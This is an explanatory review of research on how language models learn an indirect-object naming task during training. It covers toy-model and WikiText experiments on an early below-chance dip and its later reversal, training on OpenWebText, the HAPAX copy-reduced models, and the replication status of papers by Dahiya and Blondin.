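The copying examples made up 90, 95 or 98 percent of the training data. At 95 percent, a model that always copies the last symbol is right on 19 of 20 examples, but it answers "a" on every exception. A model trained on this data could learn the common rule first and the exception later.

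At each checkpoint, they replaced the last symbol of an exception with an unrelated one, *c*, and measured the change in b's logit minus a's. If the model learns the two rules in that order, we can predict the result:

| Stage | Answer to [a, b, a] | Answer to [a, b, c] | Effect of the replacement on b's logit minus a's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows only the common rule | a (wrong) | c | Rises, because "a" loses its support |
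| Knows the exception too | b (right) | c | Falls, because "b" loses its support |

Eight of the ten runs used different settings, and the other two repeated the strongest configuration with new seeds. All ten dipped below chance on the exceptions, and nine showed the reversal, so a training mixture of this kind is enough to produce both effects in a toy model.

The dip's ten-out-of-ten record is less impressive than it sounds, because the model chooses from 50 or 100 symbols, so chance is only 1 or 2 percent, and any model that has learned to copy the last symbol will score close to zero on the exceptions. Because the replacement happens at the input, the reversal mostly shows that the model's answer changed. The one run without a reversal may never have learned the exception, or its effect may have changed too slowly to cross both thresholds between neighbouring checkpoints.

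By contrast, Adhikari's small models trained only on a symbolic naming task, with no competing rule. A one-layer model with two heads reached perfect accuracy. With a single head, the model gave the right and wrong names about half the probability each, even though each name raised its own logit. Copying alone therefore doesn't always favour the repeated name, a preference that every example in that training set penalised. Results from the finished models don't show whether accuracy dipped earlier in training, so evaluating early checkpoints would test whether accuracy can dip without a competing rule.

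### Mixing naming sentences into ordinary text

A second experiment varied how often a model met the naming task. Dahiya and Blondin trained eight-layer GPT-2-style models on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and replaced a share of the training sequences with naming sentences. They tested each model on names from those sentences and on *held-out* names that the sentences never used. These are the results from the main runs:

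| Share of naming sequences | Lowest accuracy during the dip, held-out names | Final accuracy, held-out names | Final accuracy, training names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | no recovery | 28.3% | 21.7% |
| 5% | 45.7% | 90.3% | 100% |
| 15% | 46.7% | 91.0% | 100% |
| 30% | no dip | 75.7% | 100% |

Only the middle rates produced a dip followed by a recovery, and they did so with all three random seeds. Models trained without naming sentences stayed below chance. Dahiya and Blondin conclude that the dip depends on how often the task appears in training and isn't an unavoidable step in learning it.

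However, the dips are shallow. The accuracy of a model guessing on 300 prompts has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so 45.7 percent is only about one and a half standard errors below chance. The lowest of several measurements also tends to fall below 50 percent by luck. Agreement across the seeds is some evidence that the dips are real, but each seed's minimum has the same bias. At 30 percent, accuracy was already above chance at the first evaluation after the start, so a very brief dip could have been missed.

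The models at 30 percent also did worse on new names than those at 5 or 15 percent, perhaps because they memorised more. The naming sentences came from a fixed pool of 4,000 sequences. Over the 40,000 training steps, a model at 30 percent was trained on each sequence about 96 times on average, compared with 16 times at 5 percent.

This experiment measured accuracy without patching, so it is evidence about the dip, not about a sign change. The models trained without naming sentences might also have recovered with longer training. They processed about 330 million tokens, less than a tenth of what Pythia 160M had processed at its lowest point.

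### Training on ordinary text alone

Two further models were trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, with no added naming sentences. Their mean LD fell to −0.260 at step 25,000 in the first run and −0.259 at step 40,000 in the second, so on a typical prompt the repeated name was about 1.3 times as probable as the right one. The first run ended at +0.141 after 200,000 steps, and the second at −0.231 after 105,000.

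The S2 patch raised LD at all but one checkpoint in the first run and at all 46 in the second. Training on ordinary text can therefore produce the early, harmful part of the pattern without deliberate exposure to the task. But neither model developed a strong preference for the right name, so we can't tell from these runs what produces the recovery or the later half of the sign change.

### Why copying comes first

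The toy task suggests a possible explanation for the order in Pythia. In ordinary text, a name that has just come up twice may be more likely to come up again than one mentioned once. Favouring repeated names would then be the common rule, and sentences like the one about Mary and John would be the exception. The WikiText models trained without naming sentences came to favour the repeated name, which fits this account. But nobody has counted how often each rule predicts the right name in the Pile, and the experimenters chose the mixture used to train the toy models.

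Dahiya and Blondin leave the question open and offer two possibilities. Suppression may become useful only after copying has raised the repeated name's score, since until then there is little to suppress. Alternatively, the training data may determine the order. They propose changing how copying develops during training and measuring the effect on suppression.

Some evidence from other behaviours makes a general cause plausible. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, compared more than 1,400 checkpoints on English text and found that the models' behaviour changed in very similar ways across three architectures, two training corpora and sizes from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. If the naming dip is one of these shared changes, its cause probably isn't specific to Pythia, though both of Dahiya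 and Blondin's explanations would still be possible.

*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* already provides a method for the experiment they propose. It describes HAPAX, a 1B model trained with less pressure to copy. HAPAX uses the same architecture, data and training settings as Pythia, but its training excludes the prediction error on tokens that continue a sequence already seen in the text. This removed 31.7 percent of the tokens from the training signal, and a stricter version removed 52.5 percent. The runs lasted 19,900 steps, well beyond the Pythia 1B floor at step 1,000, and included an ordinary model for comparison.

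Running the naming task on checkpoints from these models would show whether weaker copying makes the dip shallower and delays suppression. A negative result would be hard to interpret, because HAPAX still trains on the first token of each repeated sequence. If "John" appears again without the words that surrounded it before, the model can still learn that a name is likely to recur. A more direct intervention would exclude only the loss on repeated names.

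### Replication

Searches by title and author in October 2026 found no independent replication, review or criticism of either paper by Dahiya and Blondin. They could have missed a study that describes the same dip under another name. The longer paper is also new, having appeared in the Findings of EMNLP 2026, a conference on natural language processing.

*Detection Without Suppression* reports the dip in 15 training runs from two model families, and the later paper adds more model sizes and a third family. Other groups trained most of these models, so the dip is unlikely to come from a quirk of the researchers' own training. But the same two people designed the prompts and ran the patches, so an error in either could affect every result.

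Another group could repeat the main patch fairly easily, because the official Pythia checkpoints and the authors' code are public. Dahiya and Blondin (2026) also released the separately trained 160M model as *Pythia-160M Retrained (seed 42), dense checkpoints*. That run stops at step 10,000, about 7 percent of the official training length, so its "mature" checkpoint comes much earlier in training than Pythia's. The run is therefore better suited to checking the early effect and its timing than the size of the late effect.

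The closest outside result comes from Li and Sreedhar's *What a Small Autoregressive Transformer Briefly Learns and Then Forgets*, in which they trained an 11.5-million-parameter model on simple stories with five random seeds. On three of eight tests of structure, performance peaked between steps 180 and 2,130 and then collapsed in every seed. Early checkpoints can therefore show reproducible behaviour that the finished model lacks. Pythia, by contrast, recovers from an early failure rather than losing an early ability.
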